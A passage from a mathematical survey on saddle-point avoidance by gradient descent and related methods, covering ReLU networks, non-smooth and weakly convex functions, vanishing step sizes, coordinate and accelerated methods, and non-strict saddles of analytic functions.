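They apply the theorem to networks with one input and one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons. The output is c + Σⱼ vⱼ·max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ), and the loss is the squared error integrated over an interval. The target is a straight line with nonzero slope. This function is easy to learn, but it is useful here because Cheridito and colleagues had classified all the critical points in earlier work.

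Some of the saddles lie outside any suitable U. At these saddles, the kink of some neuron is at an end of the interval, so the neuron outputs zero throughout the interval, but an arbitrarily small change in its weights can activate it. The loss has no Hessian at these saddles. Cheridito and colleagues replace the gradient with respect to this neuron's weights with a formula that continues smoothly from the active side.

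The replacement does not affect trajectories that converge to such a saddle. Once wx + b is negative on the whole interval, the neuron's gradient is zero and its weights stop changing, so they cannot converge to the borderline position. A trajectory that converges to the saddle must therefore eventually keep the neuron active or exactly on the borderline, and the two formulas agree in both cases. There are only finitely many combinations of borderline neurons, so the proof can treat each combination separately.

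For almost every step size, gradient descent avoids all saddles that have no vanishing neuron (a neuron with w = b = 0), except for some where every neuron outputs zero on the whole interval, so the network computes a constant function.

For some starts this also identifies the limit. If the target has slope s and the interval has length ℓ, the loss at a critical point without vanishing neurons is either zero or

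s²ℓ³ / (12(n + 1)⁴) for some even n ≤ N.

At level n, the network's output zigzags around the target line with n equally spaced kinks. For the target x on [0, 1] and four neurons, the possible nonzero losses at critical points are 1/12, 1/972 and 1/7500. Only saddles that use all four neurons have a loss of 1/7500. Gradient descent avoids these saddles for almost every step size and almost every starting point from which it converges, so a limiting loss below 1/972 must then be zero.

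If all neurons are inactive at the start, only the constant c can change, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to a poor local minimum with loss 1/12. The set of such starting points has positive measure. Saddle avoidance does not rule out convergence to these minima.

The October 2026 proof for two ReLU neurons, described in the background section, smooths the loss instead of extending the theorem. It uses gradient flow, so it does not have to exclude any step sizes.

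### A once-differentiable function with an attracting saddle

These results might suggest that a direction in which f decreases quadratically is enough for avoidance, with or without a Hessian. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, give a counterexample:

f(x, y) = (|x| + |y|)² − 2x² = y² + 2|xy| − x².

The function is differentiable at the origin with gradient zero, and it equals −x² along the x-axis. But it has a kink along the y-axis, where the term 2|xy| forms a valley. A trajectory of steepest descent that starts close enough to the y-axis reaches the axis and then follows it to the origin, since f = y² there. Solving the flow in each quadrant shows that this happens for all starting points with |y| ≥ (1 + √2)|x|, a region that covers a quarter of the plane.

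Smoothing the kink does not help. The Moreau envelope of f with parameter μ is

f_μ(x) = min over z of f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2μ).

For small μ, it has the same critical points as f and a Lipschitz gradient. For μ = 1/8, we can compute it explicitly near the two axes:

| Region | Envelope |
|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ \|y\|/5 | 4x² + (4/5)y² |
| \|y\| ≤ \|x\|/3 | 4y² − (4/3)x² |

The envelope still decreases quadratically along the x-axis, and its gradient has Lipschitz constant L = 8. In the first region, gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 8α and y by 1 − 1.6α. For any α < 1/8, x shrinks faster than y, so the trajectory stays in the region and converges to the origin. The origin therefore attracts a set of positive measure for every step size below 1/L.

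The gradient-descent map for these step sizes is invertible with a Lipschitz inverse, so preimages of null sets are null. But the local part of the proof fails. The curvature in the x-direction is 8 in the first region and −8/3 in the second, and both regions reach the origin. The envelope therefore has no Hessian there, and g has no linear part that could define an unstable direction.

### Active strict saddles

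Davis and Drusvyatskiy recover saddle avoidance by restricting how the function may fail to be smooth. They consider weakly convex functions, which become convex after adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖². An active manifold at a critical point is a smooth surface M through that point along which f is smooth. At nearby points off M, every subgradient (the substitute for the gradient at a kink) must be longer than some fixed positive number. An active strict saddle is a critical point with an active manifold along which f has negative curvature in some direction.

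The function |x| − y² has such a saddle at the origin. Its active manifold is the y-axis, where it equals −y², and off the axis its subgradients have length at least 1. Under steepest descent, x reaches zero in finite time and |y| grows exponentially unless y starts at zero, so only points on the x-axis flow to the saddle. In the counterexample, the slope across the y-axis is 2|y|, which is zero at the origin, so the y-axis is not an active manifold there.

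The reason avoidance works is that suitable algorithms turn the non-smooth problem into a smooth one near the saddle. The proximal point method replaces x with the minimiser z in the definition of the envelope. For |x| − y² with μ < 1/2, it sends

(x, y) to (0, y/(1 − 2μ)) whenever |x| ≤ μ.

This map is smooth near the origin, although the function is not, and it expands the y-direction. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that the same is true at every active strict saddle. Near the saddle, the method lands on the active manifold and its update map is continuously differentiable, with a Jacobian that has an eigenvalue above 1 at the saddle. They prove the same for the proximal gradient method, which handles a sum of a smooth and a non-smooth function, and for the proximal linear method, which handles a convex function of a smooth map.

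Jumping onto a manifold destroys the Luzin property, because the map flattens an open strip onto a line. Davis and Drusvyatskiy therefore modify the methods so that each step goes only a fraction β of the way to the new point. In the example, x is then multiplied by 1 − β at each step instead of becoming zero. For small enough β, these relaxed versions of the proximal point and proximal gradient methods avoid all active strict saddles. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove only local escape for the proximal linear method, because they have no global Lipschitz bound on its update map.

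They also show that most functions in a broad class satisfy the condition. If f is weakly convex and semi-algebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial inequalities describe its graph, then for almost every vector v, each critical point of f(x) − v·x is either a local minimum or an active strict saddle. For instance, subtracting 0.4y from the counterexample replaces the attracting saddle with a local minimum at (0, 0.2) and two ordinary strict saddles at (±0.1, 0.1). The cone of starting points that led to the attracting saddle now surrounds a valley that leads to that minimum.

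For smooth functions, Sard's theorem gives the stronger result that almost every such tilt makes all critical points non-degenerate and therefore isolated. The tilted function then has no continua of saddles and no non-strict saddles. But a tilt generally breaks the symmetries of matrix factorisation and neural networks, so this result does not show that degenerate saddles are rare in the original losses.

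## Update rules that change from step to step

Gradient descent with a fixed step size applies the same map at every step, and the line search in the previous section eventually does too. Many methods never settle on a single map. The most common case is a schedule of step sizes α(0), α(1), α(2), … that the user chooses in advance and that shrinks towards zero. Step k then applies the map

gₖ(x) = x − α(k)∇f(x).

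All these maps leave the critical points of f fixed, so a saddle could still attract trajectories. Most of the avoidance proof still works, because we can cover the saddles with countably many balls and take preimages one map at a time. But the centre-stable manifold theorem no longer applies, because it concerns a single map applied repeatedly.

### Why shrinking steps defeat the standard theorem

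The theorem relies on a fixed rate of expansion, meaning that while a trajectory stays near the saddle, its distance from the manifold grows at every step by at least some fixed factor above 1. If −c is a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at the saddle, the derivative of gₖ stretches vectors along the corresponding eigenvector by 1 + cα(k), which tends to 1 as the steps shrink. The maps approach the identity, so no single factor above 1 works for all of them. Muşat and Boumal explain that earlier theorems for changing maps do not help because they require every map to contract and expand at the same rates.

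A quadratic shows what can replace the fixed rate. After k steps, the coordinate along the eigenvector is its starting value times

(1 + cα(0))(1 + cα(1)) ⋯ (1 + cα(k−1)).

Let S be the sum of these k step sizes. Expanding the product shows that it is at least 1 + cS, and since 1 + t ≤ eᵗ, it is at most e^(cS). The product therefore tends to infinity exactly when the step sizes have an infinite sum.

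For f = (x² − y²)/2 and α(k) = 1/(k + 2), the products simplify to

x(k) = x(0)/(k + 1) and y(k) = (k + 2)y(0)/2.

The stable set is still the line y = 0, but y now grows linearly instead of exponentially. Starting from (1, 10⁻⁶), y takes about two million steps to reach 1, compared with 145 for a constant step size of 0.1.

The step sizes α(k) = 1/(k + 2)² have a finite sum, and gradient descent started at (x, y) converges to about (0.5x, 1.84y), which is not a critical point unless the start is the origin. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2019) point out this failure in *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points: The case of vanishing step-sizes*.

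Such schedules do avoid strict saddles, but for the uninteresting reason that they avoid every null set. Suppose that the gradient is L-Lipschitz and that the step sizes α(k) are all below 1/L and have a finite sum. The distance between two trajectories then never falls below a fixed fraction of its initial value. This fraction is the product of the numbers 1 − α(k)L, which is positive. The map from starting points to limits therefore has a Lipschitz inverse, so only a null set of starting points can converge to points in a given null set. The strict saddles form a null set because the countably many surfaces of the covering argument contain them all. An isolated minimum is also a null set, so gradient descent avoids it too.

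### The 2019 theorem and its correction

Lee and colleagues' 2017 paper left open whether gradient descent with vanishing steps avoids strict saddles. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang proved that it does if the saddles are isolated, f is twice continuously differentiable with a Lipschitz gradient, and the step size α(k) tends to zero no faster than a constant times 1/k. They also cover mirror descent, the proximal point method and gradient descent on curved spaces.

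Their proof places the saddle at the origin and writes each step as

x(k+1) = (I − α(k)H)x(k) + remainder,

where H is the Hessian at the saddle. The argument that Cheridito and colleagues used for a single map, known as the Lyapunov–Perron method, then shows that the starting points near the saddle that converge to it lie on a graph.

The conference version of the paper states the result for both isolated and non-isolated saddles. Muşat and Boumal report that its authors have since confirmed that the proof does not cover the non-isolated case. The obstacle is the local theorem, which places every trajectory that stays near the saddle on a surface whose points all converge to that saddle. This is impossible when other saddles lie arbitrarily close by, because gradient descent started at one of them stays there.

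Schaeffer and McCalla also studied schedules, for functions with an L-Lipschitz gradient and steps below 2/L. They allow finitely many changes of a constant step size, or a rule α(k+1) = h(α(k)) that contracts towards a positive limit. We can turn such a rule into a single map by treating the step size as an extra coordinate:

(x, α) goes to (x − α∇f(x), h(α)).

If the step sizes converge to a positive limit, this map still has an unstable direction at a strict saddle. But if they converge to zero, its derivative in the x-directions is the identity there, so the instability disappears. A contraction towards zero would also make the step sizes shrink geometrically, so their sum would be finite.

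### A centre-stable theorem without a fixed rate

Muşat and Boumal (2026) proved a theorem that lets the rates of expansion approach 1. Place the saddle at the origin and compare each map gₖ with a linear map Tₖ, normally its derivative there. Split the space as ℝᵈ = E_cs ⊕ E_u, choose a norm on each part, and let the norm of a vector be the larger of the norms of its two components. The pair (gₖ, Tₖ) is pseudo-hyperbolic on a neighbourhood U of the origin, with constants μ(k), λ(k) and ε(k), if

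- gₖ fixes the origin, and Tₖ maps E_cs into E_cs and E_u into E_u;
- ‖Tₖy‖ ≤ λ(k)‖y‖ for y in E_cs and ‖Tₖz‖ ≥ μ(k)‖z‖ for z in E_u, where 1 ≤ λ(k) < μ(k);
- gₖ − Tₖ has a Lipschitz constant of at most ε(k) on U, where ε(k) < (μ(k) − λ(k))/4.

So μ(k) bounds the expansion in the unstable directions from below, λ(k) bounds the expansion in the other directions from above, and ε(k) bounds the nonlinearity. The constants may change with k, but the subspaces and norms may not. The theorem also requires that

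Σ ε(k)/(μ(k) − 2ε(k)) = ∞.

The condition requires ε(k), the bound on the nonlinearity, to be large. Since ε(k) is only an upper bound, we can always raise it to just below a quarter of μ(k) − λ(k), so the condition in effect limits how fast this difference may shrink.

If the pairs satisfy all these conditions on the whole space, there are functions φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … from E_cs to E_u, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, such that x(k) lies on the graph of φₖ for every bounded trajectory and every k. These graphs replace the single manifold, and gₖ maps the graph of φₖ into the graph of φₖ₊₁.

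The function f = x²/2 − y²/2 + x²y shows why the graph has to move. Its only critical point is the origin, a strict saddle, and one step of gradient descent sends

(x, y) to ((1 − α)x − 2αxy, (1 + α)y − αx²).

For a constant step size α, substituting y = ax² and comparing the x² terms gives a = 1/(3 − α). The centre-stable manifold is therefore close to y = 0.4x² for α = 0.5 and close to y = x²/3 for very small α. If the step sizes decrease from 0.5 to zero and their sum is infinite, a trajectory that converges to the saddle must lie on a different curve at each step. The coefficient of x² in these curves starts between 1/3 and 0.4 and tends to 1/3.

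### How the proof constructs the graphs

Muşat and Boumal extend the gap V from the background section to a general graph. Let V(x, φ) be the distance from x to the graph of φ, measured along E_u, where φ(0) = 0 and φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

1. Let Γₖφ be the function whose graph gₖ carries into the graph of φ. To find its value at a point of E_cs, we solve one equation in E_u, which has exactly one solution by a contraction argument. This requires inverting Tₖ only on E_u, so gₖ itself need not be invertible.
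2. One step increases the distance by at least a known factor above 1: V(gₖ(x), φ) ≥ (μ(k) − 2ε(k)) V(x, Γₖφ).
3. Fix a step m, take the flat graph φ = 0 after a much later step n, and apply Γₙ, Γₙ₋₁, …, Γₘ to it in turn. Call the result ψₙ. Combining the inequalities in step 2 shows that the unstable part of x(n+1) is at least V(x(m), ψₙ) times the product of the factors μ(k) − 2ε(k) from k = m to n.
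4. This product tends to infinity as n grows, because each factor exceeds 1 + 2ε(k) and the sum in the theorem is infinite. If the trajectory is bounded, V(x(m), ψₙ) must therefore tend to zero.
5. Each Γₖ also brings functions closer together, by a factor of at most (λ(k) + ε(k))/(μ(k) − 2ε(k)). The infinite sum makes the product of these factors tend to zero, so the functions ψₙ converge to a limit φₘ. The point x(m) lies on its graph.

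In practice, the conditions hold only near the saddle. Muşat and Boumal therefore require them only in a small ball and from some step K onwards, and they bound the nonlinearity by ε(k)/4. They then change the maps outside a smaller ball B so that the conditions hold everywhere, which doesn't affect trajectories inside B. Let W be the union of the graphs of φₖ for k ≥ K. If a trajectory stays in B from some step m ≥ K onwards, its points from then on lie in W.

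Each graph is a null set because E_u is at least one-dimensional, so W is null too. The covering argument completes the proof. If every map gₖ has the Luzin N⁻¹ property, the set of starting points that lead to any such saddle is null, even if the saddles form a continuum.

### Checking the conditions for gradient descent

Suppose α(k) tends to zero, and let −c be the negative eigenvalue of H closest to zero. The linear maps Tₖ = I − α(k)H all have the same eigenvectors as H, so we can let E_u contain the directions of negative curvature and E_cs the rest.

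On E_u, every vector grows by a factor of at least μ(k) = 1 + cα(k). On E_cs, a Hessian eigenvalue h ≥ 0 gives the factor |1 − α(k)h|, which is at most 1 once α(k) is small enough, so we can take λ(k) = 1. The value ε(k) = cα(k)/5 is then below the limit of cα(k)/4.

The nonlinear part gₖ − Tₖ has derivative −α(k)(∇²f(x) − H). The Hessian is continuous, so it differs from H by at most c/20 in a small enough ball. In that ball, the nonlinear part has a Lipschitz constant of at most cα(k)/20 = ε(k)/4, as required. The same ball works for every k because the expansion and the nonlinear part are both proportional to α(k). For f = x²/2 − y²/2 + x²y, where c = 1, a radius of 0.01 is small enough.

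The terms of the sum are

ε(k)/(μ(k) − 2ε(k)) = (cα(k)/5)/(1 + 3cα(k)/5),

and they have an infinite sum exactly when the step sizes do. This is the same condition as for the quadratic.

Muşat and Boumal conclude that gradient descent with step sizes α(k) = α(0)/(k + 1)^γ avoids the strict saddles of any twice continuously differentiable f, for any γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1 and almost every α(0) > 0. The excluded values of α(0) come from the Luzin property, as they do for a constant step size. The result also holds if a cosine factor makes the steps rise and fall as they decay.

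Compared with the 2019 theorem, this result allows non-isolated saddles and arbitrarily large early steps, and it doesn't require a Lipschitz gradient. The steps can also shrink slightly faster than 1/k, for example like 1/(k ln k), if each map has the Luzin property. W is only a union of Lipschitz graphs, whereas the standard theorem produces a smooth manifold. Muşat and Boumal do not know whether W is more regular, but avoidance only requires W to be a null set.

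If the gradient is L-Lipschitz and the steps all stay below some number smaller than 1/L, there are no exceptional schedules. The steps don't have to shrink or even converge, as long as their sum is infinite. The same is true for the proximal point method. With larger steps, a schedule can fall outside the theorem if it keeps crossing 2/h for some positive Hessian eigenvalue h at a saddle. For h = 1, steps that alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 multiply the corresponding coordinate by −0.5 and −1.5 in turn, so its direction doesn't stay in either E_cs or E_u.

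### Why the maps must share their unstable directions

Muşat and Boumal give two matrices that show what can happen when the subspaces change:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0, 0 | −1/5, 2 | 0 and 2 |
| g₂ | 198, 1/5 | 0, 2 | 198 and 2 |

The origin is an unstable fixed point of both maps. Applying g₂ twice sends (x, y) to (39204x + 40y, 4y). Applying g₁ to this point gives

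(0, −(39204x + 40y)/5 + 8y) = (0, −7840.8x).

The terms in y cancel, so three steps send the whole plane onto the y-axis. Three more steps send the y-axis to the origin, because the result depends only on x, which is now zero. So (g₁g₂g₂)² = 0, and every starting point reaches the unstable fixed point after six steps.

This happens because applying g₂ twice maps the y-axis, the unstable direction of g₁, to the line through (10, 1), which g₁ sends to zero. The example also works when g₁ is invertible. If we replace its upper-left entry with 10⁻⁶, both maps are invertible and each still has the eigenvalue 2. The product g₁g₂g₂ then has complex eigenvalues of absolute value about 0.56, so repeating these three steps makes the iterates converge to the origin from every starting point.

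This cannot happen for gradient descent, because all the derivatives at a given saddle have the form I − α(k)H and so share the eigenvectors of H. The same argument does not apply to methods that update one coordinate at a time, because their derivatives need not share eigenvectors.

### Randomised coordinate descent

At each step, randomised coordinate descent picks a coordinate i uniformly at random and changes only that coordinate, by −α times the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. All partial derivatives are zero at a saddle, so the method stays there whichever coordinate is picked, whereas the noise added in some stochastic methods pushes them away.

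For f = xy, which has a strict saddle at the origin, the two possible updates are

(x, y) to (x − αy, y) and (x, y) to (x, y − αx).

Each update has 1 as its only eigenvalue, so neither has an unstable direction, but combining them creates one. If the updates alternate, we can treat each pair as one map, which has an eigenvalue of about 1.105 when α = 0.1. Lee and colleagues use this approach for coordinate descent in a fixed order. If the order is random, no finite block of updates repeats forever. For almost every random sequence, the starting points that converge to the saddle form a line through the origin, but its slope depends on the sequence.

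Chen, Li and Li (2025) extend this analysis to general functions in *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points*. They use Lyapunov exponents, the long-run average growth rates of log‖v‖ when the linearised updates act on a vector v. At every strict saddle, the largest exponent is positive if α is small enough. For almost every sequence of coordinates, the saddle then has a centre-stable manifold of dimension at most d − 1, which depends on the sequence. By Fubini's theorem, the method converges to the saddle with probability zero when both the starting point and the sequence are random.

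The theorem assumes that the step size is fixed and below 1/M, where M bounds the norm of the Hessian everywhere, and that the Hessian is locally Lipschitz near each strict saddle. It also assumes that the strict saddles are non-degenerate, so they are isolated and there are only countably many.

Non-degeneracy also matters for the result at a single saddle. The random manifold is guaranteed to contain a trajectory only if the trajectory stays within a certain distance of the saddle. This distance varies along the sequence and can shrink, though more slowly than any exponential. Chen and colleagues therefore show that almost every trajectory that converges to the saddle does so exponentially fast. Each step has probability at least 1/d of choosing a coordinate with the largest partial derivative, so by the law of large numbers such choices make up at least that share of the steps in the long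 run. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, these steps are enough to make f, and then x, converge exponentially.

When the saddles form a continuum, a trajectory that converges to a neighbouring saddle stays a positive distance from the centre of its ball and can end up outside the shrinking region, so the covering argument does not carry over directly.

An earlier proof by Chen and co-authors needed random step sizes and a condition that excluded some simple Hessians, including that of x² − y², but the 2025 proof needs neither. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang left open whether the result holds for block coordinate descent with vanishing steps. Even when the blocks are updated in a fixed order, the derivative of a full sweep is I − αH plus terms of order α². Its unstable directions therefore generally change with the step size, so the theorem of Muşat and Boumal does not apply directly.

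### Accelerated methods with varying momentum

Accelerated methods add momentum by first moving further in the direction of the last step:

y(k) = x(k) + β(k)(x(k) − x(k−1)), x(k+1) = y(k) − α∇f(y(k)).

Nesterov's method uses β(k) = k/(k + 3), which tends to 1. The next point depends on the last two, so the update is a map Pₖ on pairs (x(k), x(k−1)) in ℝ²ᵈ. These maps change with k, but unlike gradient-descent maps with vanishing steps, they don't approach the identity. Along an eigenvector with Hessian eigenvalue −c, the growth factors t of the limiting map P satisfy

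t² = (1 + αc)((1 + β)t − β),

where β is the limit of β(k). One solution is always above 1. For αc = 0.1 and β = 1, it is about 1.43, compared with 1.1 for gradient descent.

Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2023), in *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, answer the open question of whether Nesterov's method with varying momentum avoids strict saddles. They show that, under smoothness conditions on f, for almost every step size and almost every starting pair, the method does not converge to a given strict saddle. In the proof, they replace Pₖ with P after some step r, so that the standard theorem applies to the remaining steps, and then let r tend to infinity.

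This result covers one saddle at a time, so it extends to countably many saddles but not to a continuum of them. For convergence to a local minimum, Dixit and colleagues assume that the function is coercive (it tends to infinity far from the origin) and Morse (all its critical points are non-degenerate), so its saddles are isolated.

Muşat and Boumal ask which other algorithms their method covers, and we can check that their theorem also handles these momentum methods. At a strict saddle, we let the linear map Tₖ be the derivative of P for every k. For large k, Pₖ differs from this linear map near the saddle only by a map with a small Lipschitz constant, so the same μ, λ and ε work for all these steps, and the sum in the theorem is infinite. If f has an L-Lipschitz gradient, α < 1/L and no β(k) is zero, every Pₖ has an invertible derivative and hence the Luzin property. The method then avoids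 all strict saddles, isolated or not. For Nesterov's choice, where β(0) = 0, we have to start counting at k = 1.

Both results assume that the starting pair is drawn from a probability density on ℝ²ᵈ. Users usually set x(−1) = x(0) and choose only x(0) at random. Such pairs have measure zero in ℝ²ᵈ, so neither result by itself covers this choice.

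## Non-strict saddles: why no general avoidance theorem can hold

All the avoidance proofs so far rely on an unstable direction, along which small deviations from the saddle grow. A non-strict saddle has no such direction to first order, so for a small enough step size α, the centre-stable manifold W is a full neighbourhood of the saddle. The theorem then implies only that trajectories that stay near the saddle start near it.

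No proof can show that gradient descent avoids all non-strict saddles, because some of them attract a set of initial points with positive measure. In 2016, Lee and colleagues defended the strictness assumption by citing the computational hardness of recognising local minima with degenerate Hessians, but a cubic in one variable gives a more direct reason for it.

### A cubic in one variable

The function f(x) = x³ has a single critical point at 0, where its second derivative is zero. The function is lower on the left and higher on the right, so 0 is a non-strict saddle. One step of gradient descent gives

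x(k+1) = x(k) − 3αx(k)² = x(k)(1 − 3αx(k)).

If x(k) lies between 0 and 1/(3α), the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1. The sequence then decreases and stays positive, so it has a limit, which must be 0 because that is the only fixed point. If the sequence starts at exactly 1/(3α), it reaches 0 in one step. If it starts above 1/(3α), the first step makes it negative, and from any negative value it goes to −∞. The stable set of the saddle is therefore the interval [0, 1/(3α)].

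Taking reciprocals gives the rate of convergence:

1/x(k+1) = 1/x(k) + 3α/(1 − 3αx(k)).

Each step of gradient descent on x³ adds slightly more than 3α to 1/x, and the excess vanishes as x tends to zero, so x(k) is about 1/(3αk) for large k. With step size α = 0.1 and x(0) = 1, gradient descent needs about 3,300 steps to reach 0.001, compared with 31 on x², where 0 is a minimum. At x = 0.001 the gradient of x³ is only 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a program that stops when the gradient is small would report success.

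A smaller step size α lengthens the interval [0, 1/(3α)] of starting points from which gradient descent converges to the saddle. Requiring a Lipschitz gradient does not prevent this convergence either, because we can change x³ outside [−1, 1] so that its gradient is L-Lipschitz and the function still increases everywhere. The modified function satisfies every assumption of the theorem of Panageas and Piliouras except strictness, yet gradient descent from a point drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] converges to the saddle with probability 1/2.

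### One flat direction

Directions of positive curvature do not help trajectories escape. For example, gradient flow on x² + y³ converges to the saddle from the whole half-plane y ≥ 0. Every trajectory with y > 0 arrives along the y-axis because x shrinks much faster than y. Adding squares of new variables to the function gives examples in any dimension.

This behaviour is typical when the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue and the rest are positive. Suppose that f is analytic and the critical point is isolated. Let s be the coordinate along the zero eigenvector. For each small s, we minimise f over the other coordinates, which is possible because f curves upwards in them. Let c·sᵐ be the lowest-order term of the result, apart from a constant. Near the critical point, gradient flow quickly brings trajectories close to a curve tangent to the zero eigenvector, and the sign of c·sᵐ determines which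 way they then move:

- If m is odd, the flow along one half of the curve leads to the saddle, which attracts an open set.
- If m is even and c is negative, the flow leads away from the saddle on both sides. The stable set is a surface of dimension d − 1 and has measure zero.
- If m is even and c is positive, the point is a local minimum.

For example, y² − x⁴ and x² + y³ have the same Hessian eigenvalues at the origin, but gradient flow on y² − x⁴ converges to the saddle only from the line x = 0.

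Szafraniec (2020), in *On the stable set of an analytic gradient flow*, proves the odd case in terms of the Milnor number. This is the number of critical points, real or complex, into which a small generic tilt of the function splits the original one. Here it equals m − 1, so an even Milnor number means that the saddle attracts an open set. One of Szafraniec's examples, with its sign reversed for descent, is

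f = x² + y² + (z − w)² + 2xyz + y²z² − x⁵ − z⁵.

For small fixed z, the minimum over the other variables is at x = y = 0 and w = z, where f = −z⁵. So m = 5, the Milnor number is 4, and the origin attracts an open set in ℝ⁴.

### Two cubics with the same Hessian

With two or more zero eigenvalues, this test no longer applies. Consider the functions

x³ − 3xy² and x³ + 3xy².

The functions x³ − 3xy² and x³ + 3xy² each have only one critical point, a saddle at the origin, where the Hessian is zero and the Milnor number is 4. Gradient flow avoids the saddle of x³ − 3xy² but converges to the saddle of x³ + 3xy² from a quarter of the plane.

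**Three rays.** Let z = x + iy. Then x³ − 3xy² is the real part of z³, and gradient flow becomes z' = −3z̄², where z̄ = x − iy. Along a trajectory,

d/dt z³ = 3z²z' = −9|z|⁴,

which is a real number. The imaginary part of z³ therefore never changes, while the real part decreases. A trajectory can converge to the origin only if the imaginary part is zero from the start, which means that it starts on one of six rays at multiples of 60°. The real part must also decrease to zero, so it has to be positive at the start. This leaves the positive x-axis and the two rays at 120° to it. On each of these rays |z|' = −3|z|², so the flow does converge. The stable set consists of three rays and has no area.

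The same conservation law holds for the real part of any holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function F of several complex variables, as Brasselet and Grulha (2026) recall in *The Suspension of the Milnor Fiber as a Local Conley Index*. Any trajectory that converges to a critical point q must start where the imaginary part of F equals its value at q. If F is not constant, these starting points form a set of measure zero, so no critical point of the real part, however degenerate, attracts a set of positive measure.

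Gradient descent does not conserve the imaginary part of z³ exactly, but the stable set still has zero area. Near the origin, one step multiplies small areas by 1 − 36α²|z|². Each step has length 3α|z|², and by the Łojasiewicz argument the total length of a converging trajectory is finite. The sum of |z(k)|² is therefore finite, so areas shrink by at most a bounded factor in total, and a set of positive area cannot shrink to a point.

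**A quarter of the plane.** In polar coordinates, x³ + 3xy² = r³p(θ) with p(θ) = cos θ (2 − cos 2θ). Gradient flow becomes

r' = −3r²p(θ) = −3r² cos θ (2 − cos 2θ),
θ' = −r p'(θ) = −3r sin θ cos 2θ.

The distance r shrinks when cos θ is positive and grows when it is negative. The angle behaves as follows:

- If |θ| < 45°, then θ' has the opposite sign to θ, so the angle tends to zero. Since cos θ stays positive, r tends to zero as well.
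- If θ = ±45°, the angle stays fixed and r' = −3√2 r², so the trajectory converges along the ray.
- If 45° < |θ| < 135°, then |θ| increases towards 135°. Between any such angle and 90°, r shrinks by only a finite factor, because dr/dθ is a bounded multiple of r there. Beyond 90° it grows, and the trajectory leaves.
- If |θ| ≥ 135°, the angle never returns to the half-plane x > 0, and r grows.

The stable set is exactly the sector |y| ≤ x.

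The change of variables u = x + y and v = x − y confirms this. The function becomes (u³ + v³)/2, and the flow becomes u' = −3u² and v' = −3v². Each equation is the flow of the one-variable cubic, so a trajectory converges if and only if u and v both start at zero or above. Gradient descent also separates in these variables, and it converges to the saddle exactly when u and v both start between 0 and 1/(3α). In the xy-plane, these starting points form a square of area 1/(18α²), or about 5.6 for α = 0.1.

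### Rescaling one coordinate

The cubics x³ + axy² show where the transition occurs. When a ≠ 0, the origin is an isolated saddle with zero Hessian, and the same polar calculation gives its stable set under gradient flow.

| a | Stable set of the origin |
|---|---|
| a < 0 | three rays |
| 0 < a ≤ 3/2 | the positive x-axis |
| a > 3/2 | the sector \|y\| ≤ x√(2 − 3/a) |

Replacing y with sy multiplies a by s², so a change of units can move a function across the threshold at 3/2. In Szafraniec's example, x³ + 3xy², the saddle attracts a quarter of the plane. Replacing x with √3x turns the function into a multiple of x³ + xy², whose saddle attracts only a single trajectory.

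Using a different step size for each coordinate has the same effect. On x³ + xy² with equal step sizes, the flow reaches the saddle only from the positive x-axis. If y moves three times as fast, so that y' = −6xy instead of −2xy, the flow reaches the saddle from the whole sector |y| ≤ √3x, a third of the plane.

A strict saddle stays strict under any smooth change of coordinates, because the number of negative Hessian eigenvalues at a critical point does not change. But for non-strict saddles, no property that these changes preserve can determine in general whether the stable set has measure zero, so the rank of the Hessian and the Milnor number cannot be complete tests.

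### How trajectories reach a saddle of an analytic function

For a general analytic f, place the saddle at the origin with f(0) = 0. Let P be the lowest-order nonzero homogeneous part of the Taylor series, k its degree, and p the restriction of P to the unit sphere. Writing x = ru, with r = |x| and u a unit vector, we get

r' = −r^(k−1) (k p(u) + small terms),
u' = −r^(k−2) (∇p(u) + small terms),

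where the small terms vanish as r tends to zero. To leading order, the direction u moves downhill on p, and r shrinks wherever p is positive.

A direction where p has a positive, non-degenerate local minimum therefore attracts all nearby directions as r shrinks, so the saddle attracts an open set. Szafraniec derives this criterion from Moussu's *Sur la dynamique des gradients* (1997). If p instead has a non-degenerate saddle with a positive value, infinitely many trajectories converge to the origin, but they need not fill an open set.

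For x³ + 3xy², p has a local minimum at θ = 0 with value 1, so the criterion applies. The criterion depends only on the cubic terms, so adding terms of order four or higher cannot remove the trap, but adding a linear term −cx can. If c > 0, a true local minimum appears at x = √(c/3), y = 0, and every trajectory from the old sector converges to it. If c < 0, there are no critical points, and any trajectory passes through in at most π/√(3|c|) units of time, which is about 1,800 for c = −10⁻⁶.

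Moussu's main theorem guarantees that some trajectories converge to the saddle. With signs reversed for descent, it applies to critical points u of p where p(u) > 0 and every eigenvalue of the Hessian of p is below k p(u). For each such u, there is exactly one smooth analytic curve through the saddle in direction u that the flow follows. Every positive maximum of p meets these conditions, so the saddle attracts at least one trajectory whenever P is positive somewhere.

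For x³ − 3xy², these curves make up the whole stable set. For x³ + 3xy², they are only the two rays that bound the sector. The direction θ = 0 just fails the condition, because the second derivative of p and k p both equal 3 there. Infinitely many analytic curves are tangent to the x-axis at the origin, one for each value of the constant 1/u − 1/v, where u = x + y and v = x − y.

René Thom conjectured that every converging trajectory of an analytic gradient flow has a limiting direction. Moussu's paper treats special cases, and Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved the conjecture in full in *Proof of the gradient conjecture of R. Thom* (2000). They also showed that, along each trajectory converging to a saddle, f/|x|^ℓ tends to a positive number a, with only finitely many possible pairs (ℓ, a). On x² + y³, the two trajectories on the x-axis have ℓ = 2 and those with y > 0 have ℓ = 3, with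 a = 1 in both cases. Szafraniec remarks that these pairs are hard to compute in general, and so looks for criteria for counting connected components.

### Counting components

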